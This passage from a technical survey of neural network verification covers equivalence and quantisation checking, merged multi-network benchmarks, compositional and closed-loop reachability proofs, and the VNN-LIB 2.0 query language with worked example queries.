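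That makes running α,β-CROWN on a merged network the sensible first choice for a student, but the evidence is indirect. Teuber and colleagues compared networks only with their own pruned versions, and they limit their claim about specialised tools to networks with similar weights. A student will probably disagree with its teacher somewhere in any large region, so it makes sense to search for counterexamples before attempting a proof. If the user's main concern is a particular safety rule, they can check the student against that rule directly, without comparing it to the teacher.

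Another approach keeps the structure fixed and lets the weights vary. *NNV3* (Johnson, 2026) presents ModelStar, which verifies a network under weight perturbation. One proof can then cover every network whose weights stay within the chosen range, including versions that do not exist yet. VNN-LIB 2.0 also has a declaration for specifying that two networks share a structure.

Research on equivalence for large models is mostly about whether different implementations of the same model compute the same thing. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) checks this for implementations in different software frameworks by looking for rules that rewrite one computation into the other. This can catch a faulty conversion, but it doesn't measure how much a compressed model's behaviour has changed.

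### Quantised networks

A network whose weights are truncated to 16 bits still uses floating-point arithmetic. Full quantisation also replaces the values inside the network with integers. If a format has three binary places, every stored number is a multiple of 1/8, so a weight of 0.9 becomes 0.875. After each hidden layer, the network rounds its results to the nearest available value and clamps them to the format's range.

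Rounding each neuron's output makes the new network a step function instead of a piecewise linear one. If f(x) = x, and g multiplies x by 0.875 and rounds the result to the nearest eighth, then for x = 0.75, g returns 0.625, which is 0.125 less than f(x). For x = 0.25, rounding restores the correct value and the difference is zero. A verifier therefore has to allow for rounding at every neuron as well as for the changed weights.

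In *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026) enclose the whole quantization staircase, including the flat parts where values are clamped, between two parallel lines. This treats rounding and clamping as one operation, so each neuron needs one new error term instead of two. Unlike VeryDiff, their method bounds the two networks separately and subtracts the results at the end.

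They compared it on ACAS Xu with QEBVerif, an earlier tool for quantised networks that tracks the difference directly. On the two smallest input regions, the more precise version of their method gave bounds that were 70 to 85 percent narrower on average and took 65 to 80 percent less time. The results varied with the number of bits. QEBVerif's bounds were tighter on larger regions, perhaps because separate bounds usually lose more precision as the region grows. A simpler version of the method was nearly 300 times faster than QEBVerif on average.

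Debbas and colleagues treat the original network as a function on the real numbers, so their bound leaves out the rounding errors the original makes in floating point. These errors matter more in equivalence proofs than in most others, because the difference between the two networks may itself be tiny.

For this reason, Teuber and colleagues left out the 16-bit networks from the ReluDiff experiments. They note that no available equivalence verifier has a principled argument for its soundness in floating-point arithmetic. ReluDiff rounds its bounds outwards, but this protects only against errors in the verifier's calculations, not against rounding errors in the deployed networks.

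## Properties of networks joined to other networks or to a model of their surroundings

In many systems, one network's output becomes another network's input, or moves a machine whose new position is the network's next input. A property of the whole system usually depends on values passed between the parts, which users cannot name in a VNN-LIB 1.0 query. They can instead merge the parts into one network and use a standard verifier to check a property of its first inputs and last outputs, or prove something about each part and combine the proofs.

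### What the competition's merged networks contain

An ONNX file describes a graph of operations, so a script can connect the outputs of one network to the inputs of the next and save the result as a single file. Six VNN-COMP benchmarks consist of such files. For each benchmark, the last column of the table gives how many of the 13 tools in 2026 had teams that listed it as one they entered. All 13 listed ACAS Xu.

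| Benchmark | Parts of the merged file, in order | Inputs | Instances | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cGAN | Image generator, discriminator | 5 | 21 | 11 |
| Dist Shift | Image generator, digit classifier | 792 | 72 | 11 |
| LinearizeNN | Image generator, controller, linear comparison | 4 | 60 | 12 |
| ml4acopf | Predictor for a power grid, formulas for constraint violations | 22–402 | 69 | 9 |
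| cersyve | Controller, system dynamics, safety certificate | 2–6 | 12 | 11 |
| LSNC-ReLU | Controller, system dynamics, Lyapunov function | 6 | 80 | 8 |

The first three benchmarks use a generator because their inputs are images, and nobody can specify the relevant images pixel by pixel. In cGAN, the generator takes a distance and four noise values and produces a camera image of a vehicle at that distance ahead. The discriminator then estimates the distance from the image. The distance and the noise can vary within small ranges, and the verifier searches for an estimate outside a slightly wider range around the requested distance. A proof establishes that the estimate matches the requested distance to within that wider range, but the image could still be wrong because both networks could have learned the same error.

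In Dist Shift, the generator defines the input region. It takes the original image and a few numbers that describe the distortion. The query fixes the image and lets the numbers vary, so the classifier receives only images that the generator produces. Any box in pixel space that contained the sheared versions of a handwritten digit would also contain many images that are not sheared digits.

LinearizeNN concerns a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. The merged network, which has a generator in front of the controller, takes as inputs the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two values that represent changes in the surroundings. A skip connection copies these inputs to the output, so the file can include a bound on the difference between the steering command and a linear function of them. If a verifier proves that the difference never exceeds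 this bound, an engineer can analyse the aircraft's motion using the linear function and the bound instead of the network.

In ml4acopf, the second part of the file consists of formulas, not a trained network. They calculate how far the predicted grid settings violate physical constraints. VNN-LIB could not express the sines and cosines in these formulas, according to the proposers' description in Ladner and colleagues. With the formulas in the file, the query is only whether the violation can exceed a tolerance. Agate similarly turns every query and its network into a single model. CAISAR also automates some merging.

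The cersyve and LSNC-ReLU files each combine a controller with a model of the system it controls and a function called a certificate. With the certificate, one can draw conclusions about the system's whole future from a property of a single time step.

Simple merging does not work for the learned database index in NN4Sys. The proposers replaced its tree of networks with one larger network because verifiers did not support switching between networks. In principle, they could have kept the original networks by merging the first stage with each second-stage network separately. Each merged file would return both outputs, and the verifier would search for a key that the first stage sends to that second-stage network and that gets a bad prediction. Version 1.0 can express this, but it needs a separate file for every second-stage network.

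### What merging costs

A merged file may need operations that a verifier doesn't support. The ml4acopf file contains squares, sines, cosines and sigmoids, but Bright, another of the 2026 tools, supports only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLUs. Bright's developers entered only one of the six merged benchmarks, LinearizeNN. The developers of NeVer2 report a similar restriction in Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, and list no merged benchmarks. Support is improving, though. CORA's team entered only Dist Shift in 2025, according to Kaulen and colleagues, but four of the six in 2026.

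LSNC-ReLU avoids difficult operations by using a small ReLU network trained to imitate the motion of a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. More tools can read the resulting file, but a proof about the imitation doesn't automatically apply to the original equations. LSNC-ReLU still has the fewest entrants of the six, so unsupported operations can't be the only obstacle.

Merging also means that the verified file is not the deployed one, as Daggitt and colleagues objected. An aircraft would run the LinearizeNN controller but not the generator or the linear comparison. If the generator returned brightness on a scale from 0 to 1 and the controller expected 0 to 255, a verifier could correctly prove a property of a meaningless system. The user must also merge and verify everything again after changing any part.

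A guarantee proved with a generator covers only the images that the generator can produce from the chosen inputs. If the LinearizeNN generator never produces a wet runway, the proof does not cover the controller's behavior on one. A generator can also produce images that no camera would take, so a counterexample may be irrelevant to the real system, and someone has to look at the image to find out.

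### Proving each part separately

The alternative is to choose a condition on the intermediate values and use it to connect two proofs. Let f be the first network, g the second and I the condition. The user proves that:

1. for every x in the input region, f(x) satisfies I;
2. for every value that satisfies I, the output of g is acceptable.

Together, these imply that g(f(x)) is acceptable for every x in the region. This is called assume-guarantee reasoning, since the condition I is a guarantee about f and an assumption about the input to g. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) proposed the approach for systems that combine networks with conventional components, and described finding suitable assumptions as the main challenge.

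The two-neuron network from the first section shows why that is difficult. Let f compute h₁ and h₂, and let g compute the margin h₁ − h₂. For ε = 0.3, h₁ lies between 0.4 and 1.6, and h₂ between 0 and 0.8. If this box is the contract, the second proof fails, because g returns −0.4 when h₁ = 0.4 and h₂ = 0.8. The property is nevertheless true, because analysing f and g together gives a smallest margin of 0.2.

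Tighter bounds on h₁ and h₂ would not help, because each can reach these values, though not for the same input. A box cannot express this dependence between them. A verifier that examines g alone will therefore return sat with the point (0.4, 0.8), which is a counterexample to the second step but not to the property of the whole network.

A more detailed contract can fix this. One option is to cut the range of x₁ into four strips, as in the first section, which gives four smaller boxes for h₁ and h₂. The contract is then that the intermediate values lie in one of these boxes. Another option is to relate the two values directly, with a contract such as h₂ ≤ h₁ − 0.2. In this tiny example, that contract is as hard to prove as the original property.

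The number of intermediate values matters even more in practice. The cGAN generator turns five numbers into an image of 32 by 32 or 64 by 64 pixels. A box contract would let all those pixels vary independently, so it would mostly contain noise that the generator never produces. The discriminator would have to estimate the right distance for all of that noise too. Merging the two networks is better here because the verifier can then track how the pixels depend on the five inputs.

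Box contracts are more promising when only a few meaningful numbers pass between the parts. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) splits a system at such a point, with the sensor and perception on one side and the controller and dynamics on the other. The controller and dynamics are conventional components that established model-checking tools can analyse. The assumption concerns what the perception network reports to the controller, so the proof about the controller does not involve images.

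### Splitting a network to save memory

Proofs about separate parts can also help verify a single large network. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) presents CoVeNN, which cuts a network between layers and runs an existing verifier on each piece to save memory. On image classifiers of increasing depth, the verifiers α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both ran out of memory on a 24-gigabyte GPU once the network had more than nine residual blocks, each made of three convolutional layers.

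CoVeNN uses boxes as contracts and tries to tighten them. In an example with two pieces, a first, quick analysis puts the two intermediate values between −5 and 5 and between −10 and 10. This is too wide to prove the property of the second piece. CoVeNN then proceeds as follows:

1. It searches for the most extreme values that actual inputs produce, and finds ranges of −2 to 2 and −4 to 4.
2. It picks a box between the two, here −3 to 3 and −5 to 5, and asks the verifier to prove that the first piece never leaves it.
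3. The verifier cannot prove this, but the bounds it computes in the attempt do prove a larger box, −4 to 4 and −7 to 7.
4. CoVeNN uses that box as the assumption for the second piece, and the proof succeeds.

CoVeNN relies only on boxes that the verifier has proved, because an untested input might produce a value outside a sampled box. It repeats the procedure for up to four rounds and returns either unsat or unknown. It never returns sat, because a counterexample for one piece may be unreachable in the whole network.

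Duong and colleagues tested 20 robustness properties on each of seven networks, with a limit of one hour per property. Four of the networks were ResNet image classifiers. The other three were variational autoencoders (VAEs), which are trained to reproduce their input image. For the VAEs, the property was that a slightly changed image still gives a reconstruction close to the original. The table shows how many properties NeuralSAT proved alone and as part of CoVeNN.

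| Network | Layers | Neurons | NeuralSAT alone | CoVeNN without tightening | CoVeNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE, base | 20 | 43,000 | 3 | 3 | 20 |
| VAE, wide | 20 | 86,000 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| VAE, deep | 28 | 44,000 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| ResNet6 | 20 | 283,000 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| ResNet12 | 38 | 627,000 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| ResNet18 | 56 | 700,000 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| ResNet36 | 110 | 1,032,000 | 0 | 13 | 13 |
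| Total (of 140) | | | 14 | 45 | 95 |

CoVeNN had to split the largest network into three pieces. ResNet6 fitted into memory whole, so CoVeNN did not split it and proved no more of its properties than NeuralSAT did. With α,β-CROWN as the underlying verifier, CoVeNN proved 59 properties, compared with 11 for α,β-CROWN alone. Duong and colleagues attribute much of the gap between 59 and 95 to a type of layer in the autoencoders that several of α,β-CROWN's optimisations do not support. They also did not tune α,β-CROWN's many settings as its developers do for competitions.

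These results show that a loose proof can be much better than running out of memory, but not that separate proofs are better when a joint analysis is feasible. The two-neuron example suggests the opposite, and CoVeNN's tightening could not help there because the box is already as small as possible. The experiments also split single networks, where CoVeNN could choose a cut with few intermediate values, whereas someone joining two existing networks cannot choose what passes between them.

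### Control loops need reachability over time

A controller's output changes the state of the machine, and the new state is the controller's next input. A series of individually reasonable commands can therefore end in a collision. VNN-COMP checks networks in isolation, which control engineers call open-loop verification. Closed-loop verification also includes the plant, the engineers' term for the machine and its physical surroundings.

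One could merge k copies of the controller with k copies of a plant model, but k can be large. The CartPole benchmark, in which a moving cart balances a pole, runs for 10 seconds with a new command every 0.02 seconds, so k would be 500. The plant also usually changes continuously according to differential equations, while an ONNX file describes a fixed sequence of calculations.

Closed-loop tools compute reachable sets. They start with the set of possible initial states, bound the controller's output over that set, and use the plant's equations to enclose every state the system could reach before the next command. This enclosure becomes the starting set for the next step. If no enclosure contains an unsafe state within the time limit, the system is safe for that period.

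Small errors can grow quickly in this process. Suppose a cart is at position x between −1 and 1, and a controller network returns u = ½ReLU(−x) − ½ReLU(x). Each step moves the cart from x to x + u. Since u equals −x/2, every step halves the cart's distance from zero. But interval arithmetic only bounds u between −0.5 and 0.5, so it puts the next position between −1.5 and 1.5. Repeating the calculation gives a range of ±2.25 after two steps and about ±58 after ten, when the cart is within 0.001 of zero.

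The error arises because interval arithmetic ignores that u depends on x. Splitting the range at zero and keeping u as a linear expression in x removes the error. Real tools use richer descriptions for the same purpose. CROWN-Reach, for example, combines linear bounds on the network with Taylor models (polynomials with an error range) of the plant.

### What closed-loop tools solved in 2026

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the eighth annual comparison of tools for control systems with neural networks. The comparison is part of ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition that does not rank its entrants. Four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) attempted 12 benchmarks. In the table, "violated" means that a tool found a run of the system that breaks the requirement.

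| Benchmark | Result | Tools that obtained it |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | Proved | All four |
| TORA (cart with a rotating weight), 3 controllers | Proved | CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach; immrax for two controllers |
| Unicycle | Proved | CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach |
| Single pendulum | Proved | CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach |
| Attitude control of a rigid body | Proved | CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach |
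| Quadrotor | Proved | CORA, CROWN-Reach |
| Robot navigation, 2 controllers | Proved | CORA, CROWN-Reach; JuliaReach and immrax for one controller |
| Double pendulum, 2 controllers | One proved, one violated | CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach; CORA for the violation |
| VerticalCAS (aircraft collision avoidance) | Some cases proved, others violated | CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach |
| Airplane | Violated | CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach |
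| CartPole | Open | CORA proved it for a smaller set of starting states |
| Spacecraft docking | Open | JuliaReach proved it for a smaller set of starting states |

Many of the proofs are fast. Every tool proved in less than four seconds that a car with adaptive cruise control keeps a safe distance for five seconds after the car in front brakes suddenly. The quadrotor proof took longer, 33 seconds with CORA and 58 minutes with CROWN-Reach, which divided the starting states into 1,024 parts.

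In the docking benchmark, the spacecraft's permitted speed depends on its distance from the target through a formula with squares and square roots. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the lack of a solution to this non-linear requirement. CORA's developers also report that simulated runs looked stable while the computed reachable set grew uncontrollably, much as the interval bounds did for the cart. For CartPole, Sasaki and colleagues suspect that the frequent control steps make the bounds too loose.

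VerticalCAS switches between networks in the same way as the learned index in NN4Sys. It has nine networks, and the previous advisory determines which one runs next. CORA and JuliaReach needed custom algorithms to handle this switching. CROWN-Reach checks at every step that only one advisory is possible, so that it knows which network comes next.

The VerticalCAS proofs are also weaker than the original requirement, which is safety whatever accelerations the pilot chooses. The tools checked only a pilot who always picks the middle acceleration and one who always picks the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer together. For three of the four initial climb rates, the second pilot gets too close to the other aircraft, which refutes the full requirement. For the fourth, both pilots are safe, but a pilot who varies the acceleration might not be.

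The timing of the controller's commands can change the verification result. Most of the benchmarks assume that the controller's output stays constant between commands, but immrax supports only controllers that react continuously. With a continuously reacting controller, the single pendulum violates its requirement, while the other three tools proved the original version safe. The report lists immrax's result for attitude control as a violation in the results table but as a proof in the text.

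The way a network is trained can make it much faster to verify. The navigation benchmark has two controllers with the same structure, but the developers trained one on whole sets of states instead of single states. CORA proved that one safe in 2.3 seconds and the other in 412 seconds.

All 12 systems have small controllers, with at most about a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. CoVeNN's largest network has a thousand times as many neurons, but it runs only once per query. The benchmarks were the same as in 2025, and the results were essentially unchanged apart from large speed-ups in JuliaReach. Sasaki and colleagues would like larger networks in future. They would also like a standard format comparable to VNN-LIB, because the requirements are still in a plain text file.

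### Guarantees without a time limit

Reachable sets cover a limited period, at most 40 seconds in these benchmarks. An inductive invariant is a set of safe states that includes all the starting states and that the system cannot leave in one step. The system therefore never leaves the set, which extends the guarantee indefinitely. Zhou and Tripakis, in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, use such invariants to prove that neural control loops are safe for all time.

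For the cart, the positions from −1 to 1 form an invariant, and a user can prove this with two ordinary queries about the controller:

- When x is between 0 and 1, u is between −0.5 and 0.
- When x is between −1 and 0, u is between 0 and 0.5.

In the first case, x + u lies between −0.5 and 1, and in the second between −1 and 0.5, so the cart always stays within range. The two statements are a contract between the network and the plant. After retraining the controller, the user only has to repeat the two queries, because the argument about the cart stays the same.

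*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) applies this division of labour to larger systems. The user derives a specification for the network from the safety property of the whole system. A neural network verifier then proves the specification, and the user proves the rest in an interactive theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step. This approach suits systems whose physics is too complicated for a network verifier, but the user must find a specification that is strong enough for the safety proof and still true of the network.

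Invariants are rarely as easy to guess as the one for the cart. A neural certificate is a network trained to supply an invariant. In cersyve, the certificate defines a set of states, and the merged file lets a verifier check that every state in the set satisfies the safety constraint and that the system cannot leave the set in one step. An empty set would pass both checks, so the user still has to check that the set contains the system's starting states.

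LSNC-ReLU checks for stability, meaning that the system settles at a target state. Its certificate is a Lyapunov function V, which works like a measure of energy and must fall at every step. For the cart, V(x) = |x| would work, since each step halves it. Each query covers a ring of states in which V lies between two positive numbers. This excludes the target, where V cannot fall any further. The proposers chose the rings at random, so proving one instance doesn't establish stability for the whole region.

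Checking Lyapunov conditions also takes less computation than it used to. In 2025, the α,β-CROWN team reported that a new method for discarding parts of the input region already known to be safe had cut both the problem size and the running time by more than half on such functions. But the guarantee covers only the model of the plant. A Lyapunov proof for LSNC-ReLU's model of a quadrotor applies to a real quadrotor only if someone also bounds the difference between their movements and shows that V still falls despite it.

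## Stating a multi-network query in VNN-LIB 2.0

VNN-LIB 2.0, released in December 2025, lets users name several networks in one query and relate their inputs and outputs directly. They can therefore state many of the properties from the last three sections without first building a merged file.

### A monotonicity query

An earlier example was a network that predicts a component's remaining life from its wear, f(x) = ReLU(0.5 − x) + ReLU(x − 0.5), where x lies between 0 and 1. The prediction should never rise as wear increases. A counterexample is a pair x ≤ x′ with f(x) < f(x′), and the complete query for it is:

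```
(vnnlib-version <2.0>)

(declare-network f
    (declare-input X real [1])
    (declare-output Y real [1]))

(declare-network f_copy
    (equal-to f)
    (declare-input A real [1])
    (declare-output B real [1]))

(assert (>= X[0] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= A[0] 0.0))
(assert (<= A[0] 1.0))

(assert (<= X[0] A[0]))
(assert (< Y[0] B[0]))
```

The two declarations stand for two runs of the same network. X and Y are the input and output of the first run, and A and B are those of the second. The next four lines keep both wear values between 0 and 1. The last two lines describe the violation, in which the wear A is at least X but the predicted life B is longer than Y. The answer is sat, and the earlier pair, X = 0.5 and A = 1, is a counterexample.

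Self-composition needed an input stage with a minimum and a maximum to produce ordered pairs, and an output stage to subtract the results. In the VNN-LIB 2.0 query, a single assertion replaces each stage, and the verifier reads the same ONNX file the engineer deploys. If the network had more inputs, ordinary monotonicity would also need an equality for each additional input, such as `(assert (== X[1] A[1]))`.

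### The parts of a query

The version line lets a tool reject a file written for a version it does not support. Its punctuation is easy to get wrong, so it is safer to copy the line from an official example.

Each network declaration contains, in order, a name, an optional statement relating the network to an earlier one, at least one input, any hidden values, and at least one output. All declarations must come before the first assertion. In Roy and colleagues' grammar, a name starts with a letter and may contain only letters, digits and underscores. One of their examples breaks this rule with the name `f-copy`, so the query above uses `f_copy`.

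A declaration describes only a network's inputs and outputs. The user pairs each declared network with an ONNX file when starting the verifier, which then matches inputs and outputs by order, not by name. An engineer can therefore re-export a model with different internal names without rewriting the query. However, if a network takes two images of the same size, a user can list them in the wrong order and the verifier cannot detect the mistake.

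Every input and output has an element type, such as `float32` or `real`, and a shape, which must match the model exactly. For example, many exported models have an extra first dimension of size 1, so an input of ten numbers has shape `[1,10]`. A network can have several inputs and outputs. Roy and colleagues give the example of a model that takes an image and ten numbers of metadata, and returns a bounding box and 1,000 class scores.

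Hidden values are numbers computed inside the network. The line `(declare-hidden Z real [1,128] "hidden")` gives the name Z to the 128 values that the ONNX file calls "hidden". Queries can then express neural activation patterns. For example, if Z holds the sums before a ReLU layer, `(> Z[0,3] 0.0)` requires neuron 3 to be active. The verifier finds hidden values by their name in the file, so the query breaks if a new export changes that name.

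Assertions can add, subtract and multiply values, compare the results, and join comparisons with "and" and "or". There is no "not" or "if … then", so the user must still negate the property by hand. Variables can be multiplied together, so a query can require two points to lie within a given Euclidean distance of each other by comparing the squared distance with the square of the limit.

Each term in an assertion must be a constant or a single element of an input, output or hidden value. Stating that two images are equal therefore takes one equality per pixel, or 784 equalities for two handwritten digits of 784 pixels each, so image queries remain as long as they were in version 1.0. Constants must be plain decimals, so one millionth is written `0.000001`, not `1e-6`.

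### An equivalence query

For equivalence up to δ, the two declarations refer to different files. Suppose the old network computes ReLU(x), the new one computes ReLU(0.9x), and x lies between −1 and 1. With δ = 0.15, the query is:

```
(vnnlib-version <2.0>)

(declare-network old
    (declare-input X real [1])
    (declare-output Y real [1]))

(declare-network new
    (isomorphic-to old)
    (declare-input A real [1])
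    (declare-output B real [1]))

(assert (>= X[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (== A[0] X[0]))

(assert (or (> (- Y[0] B[0]) 0.15)
            (> (- B[0] Y[0]) 0.15)))
```

Each network has its own input variable, so the query needs an equality to give them the same x. The last assertion splits |Y − B| > δ into two cases because the language has no absolute value. For networks with m outputs, the "or" needs 2m such comparisons, since the property is violated if any one output differs by more than δ.

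The true difference lies between 0 and 0.1, so the answer is unsat. With δ = 0.05, it would be sat, for instance at x = 1. (A tolerance of exactly 0.1 would be a poor test, because a 32-bit file stores 0.9 as a slightly smaller number, which pushes the difference at x = 1 just above 0.1.)

If the new network is a distilled student with a different structure, the user deletes the `isomorphic-to` line and the rest of the query stays the same.

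The type rules cause trouble when the two networks use different number formats, as when comparing a 32-bit network with its 16-bit copy. The `isomorphic-to` statement permits this pairing because it requires only the shapes to match. But the query must also equate the two inputs and subtract the two outputs, and the language rejects any comparison or calculation that mixes `float32` with `float16`. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that some type conversions would be safe, but the standard does not yet allow them.

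The engineer could instead declare everything as `real`, but the verifier may then ignore rounding, which could be the difference the engineer wants to measure. The engineer could also add conversions at the start and end of the 16-bit model, but the verified file would then differ slightly from the deployed one.

### How declared relationships help a verifier

Removing `equal-to` or `isomorphic-to` from a query does not change its correct answer, so a verifier that ignores both can still be sound. The statements restrict which files the user may supply and give the verifier information it would otherwise have to infer.

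With `equal-to`, both declarations must refer to the same model. Two different files that happen to compute the same function don't qualify. The verifier can use this in two ways:

- It can reuse bounds. In the monotonicity query, both inputs range from 0 to 1, so any bounds that the verifier computes for the neurons in one run over that range also hold in the other.
- It can pair each neuron with its counterpart and bound the difference between them, as RaVeN does.

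Networks declared `isomorphic-to` each other have the same graph of operations but may have different weights. Bounds from one network don't automatically hold in the other, but the verifier can still pair their neurons, as ReluDiff and VeryDiff do. The declaration doesn't guarantee that paired neurons are similar, since two networks can have the same structure but order their neurons differently.

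Roy and colleagues expect this sharing to improve efficiency "drastically", but they report no experiments that measure it.

A network's declaration can refer only to a network whose own declaration refers to no other network, so in a fairness query with five copies of a network, the last four must all refer to the first. This rule prevents circular references without limiting what users can express, because two networks that are equal to the same third network are also equal to each other.

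### Connecting one network to the next

To express a chain, the query equates one network's output with another's input. In the small network from the first section, let f compute h₁ and h₂ from the two inputs, and let g compute the margin h₁ − h₂. For ε = 0.3, the query is:

```
(vnnlib-version <2.0>)

(declare-network f
    (declare-input X real [2])
    (declare-output H real [2]))

(declare-network g
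    (declare-input A real [2])
    (declare-output M real [1]))

(assert (>= X[0] 0.3))
(assert (<= X[0] 0.9))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.1))
(assert (<= X[1] 0.7))

(assert (== A[0] H[0]))
(assert (== A[1] H[1]))

(assert (<= M[0] 0.0))
```

The standard allows this because its typing rules treat inputs, hidden values and outputs alike, so any two elements of the same type can be set equal. The equalities force A to be f(X), so M equals g(f(X)). The smallest margin in this region is 0.2, so the correct answer is unsat.

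It is less clear whether current verifiers accept such a query. None of the 2026 competition's benchmarks available only in the 2.0 format appears to be a chain. The closest claim of support comes from PyRAT's developers, who write in the report by Ladner and colleagues that their tool now handles complex relations between inputs and networks, but do not specifically mention equalities between outputs and inputs.

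To support chains, a verifier has to do extra work because the query gives no fixed range for A. A tool that starts from a box around every input therefore has no box for g. It must first detect that A depends on f, bound the output of f, and use those bounds for g. To avoid the loose bounds of a box contract, it must also track how h₁ and h₂ both depend on X. A tool could do this by merging the networks internally, much as Agate merges a query with its network.

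Exact equality can also fail when a counterexample is checked. A counterexample to a chain must include a value for A, and a verifier may compute f(X) with slightly different rounding from the program that checks its answer. The competition's 2026 rules allow no tolerance on input conditions but accept errors of up to 0.0001 in output conditions. The published rules don't cover an equality between an output and an input, which is both kinds of condition.

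The user can replace the exact equality with two inequalities that let each element of A differ from the matching output by a tiny amount. An unsat answer still proves the original property, but a counterexample might depend on this tolerance. Merging the networks is safer until verifiers document their support for chains.

The same construction can describe a short control loop. For the cart whose controller moves it from x to x + u, the user declares the controller twice and writes `(== A[0] (+ X[0] Y[0]))`, so the second run starts from the new position. The position after two steps is A + B. A loop as long as CartPole's would need 500 declarations.

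### What the query means

Version 1.0 left room for disagreement about whether an output condition described safe outputs or violations. Version 2.0 defines the meaning of the whole query at once:

1. Choose a value for every input of every declared network.
2. Run the networks on these values to obtain all outputs and hidden values.
3. Check whether every assertion is true.

The query is sat if at least one choice of inputs makes all the assertions true, and unsat if none does. The language does not formally distinguish input conditions from output conditions. When the answer is sat, the verifier returns only the input values, since running the networks on them gives the other values.

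Step 2 depends on what the ONNX files mean, and ONNX has no formal definition of its own. It also changes with each release. Roy and colleagues deal with this by defining VNN-LIB in terms of what they call a network theory, which is a list of everything the language needs from a model format. A network theory has to specify:

- the available number types and the values they can hold;
- what counts as a model, and which inputs and outputs it has;
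- how to refer to a value inside a model;
- when two models have the same structure;
- which mathematical function each model computes;
- how comparison and arithmetic work for each number type.

The definition of VNN-LIB uses these items without specifying what they are, so if a new ONNX release adds a floating-point format, only the network theory has to change. In principle, the same query language could work with models saved in PyTorch's format.

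In practice, each network theory corresponds to one version of ONNX's set of operators, called an opset. The query does not mention the opset because the verifier reads it from the model file. If the files in one query use different opsets, the verifier should stop with an error. The opsets could easily differ in an equivalence query, where one network may be years older than the other. The user would then have to convert one of the files. Roy and colleagues report that relaxing this rule is under discussion.

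A network theory separates the two problems but doesn't solve the ONNX one. Someone still has to define what each ONNX operation computes before anyone can prove that a verifier handles real model files correctly.

*VNNLIB 2.0* (2026) defines the whole query language in Agda, an interactive theorem prover. Agda checks that the definitions of the grammar, types and meaning are consistent with one another, and tool developers can use these definitions to prove properties of their own programs. This check does not show that any existing verifier follows the standard.

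### The type `real`

With a type such as `float32`, the query is about the network as a computer runs it, including rounding. Roy and colleagues did not want to exclude the many verifiers that ignore rounding, but they wanted that choice to be visible.

VNN-LIB 2.0 addresses this with the type `real`. By using it, whoever writes the query allows the verifier to reason about real numbers and accepts that rounding could invalidate the result. The ONNX file doesn't change, and its number types no longer matter as long as the shapes match. A query that uses `real` for any variable must use it for all of them.

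Anyone who needs a guarantee about the deployed program can now specify `float32`, and a verifier that supports only real arithmetic should reject the query.

### What remains out of reach

Like version 1.0, version 2.0 cannot express a property that alternates between "for every" and "there exists", such as "for every state of the aircraft, there is a command that keeps it safe". A counterexample would be a state in which every command fails, and a query can search for a state but cannot require that every command fails in it.

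Because a query has a yes-or-no answer, a user also can't ask for a quantity directly. A user can ask whether two networks are equal up to 0.1, but finding the smallest δ up to which they are equal takes a series of queries with different values. A query can't express that a property holds for 99 percent of inputs. It can express that a control loop stays safe forever only if the user supplies an invariant that reduces the problem to a single step.

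VNN-LIB 2.0's arithmetic has no division, square roots, sines or exponentials. The user can often remove a division by multiplying both sides of the inequality. For other functions, the user can put the formula in its own ONNX file, declare it as another network and connect it with equalities. The power-grid benchmark ml4acopf could use this to keep its predictor separate from the formulas that check physical constraints, if a verifier supports the connection. Functions that neither the arithmetic nor the ONNX format can compute still can't be expressed.

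Every variable in a query must belong to a network, so version 2.0 still doesn't let users declare standalone variables, such as a₀ and a₁ in the earlier example. One workaround is to declare a second network that returns its inputs unchanged and use those inputs as the missing variables, but this requires an extra model file just to introduce two variables.

Roy and colleagues have already received proposals to extend VNN-LIB 2.0. One would let queries refer to a network's derivatives. Queries could then express monotonicity using a single run of the network, since a smooth function is increasing wherever its derivative is positive. Another proposal would add a standard format for proof certificates, which let a separate program check an unsat answer.

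### Support in tools

A verifier can support only part of the language, such as queries with a single network or with only linear arithmetic. The standard defines named subsets of the language, and a verifier can report which features it supports through a standard command. This lets developers adopt the new format before they add new capabilities.

*VNN-LIB Solver Database* collects these reports. Its maintainers' scripts install each registered verifier, run the command and store the output. A companion program, `vnnfilter`, searches the records, for example for verifiers that support both polynomial arithmetic and convolution. The database records only what each verifier reports about itself, so a match doesn't guarantee that the verifier can solve a given query in reasonable time.

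The standard's developers also provide parsers, so teams no longer have to write their own. Daggitt announced libraries for C++, Python, Julia and Agda, and reported that the parsers were between 2 and 1,000 times faster than those in some existing verifiers. To upgrade a verifier, its developers add the library, change the code that reads the property, and support the new command-line format. Daggitt also planned to send a team of students to help them.

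By the 2026 competition, all 24 main-track benchmarks had both a 1.0 and a 2.0 version, and tools used the 1.0 version when the 2.0 version contained a construct they did not support. So a good score on the main track is not evidence that a tool supports version 2.0. SobolBox, for example, reads only version 1.0. The organisers aim to move entirely to version 2.0 in 2027.

### Results on the 2.0-only benchmarks

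The four benchmarks that exist only in the 2.0 format are a better test, because tools could not use an earlier format instead. They have no published descriptions, but their names suggest that each tests a different new feature. Two probably declare several networks.

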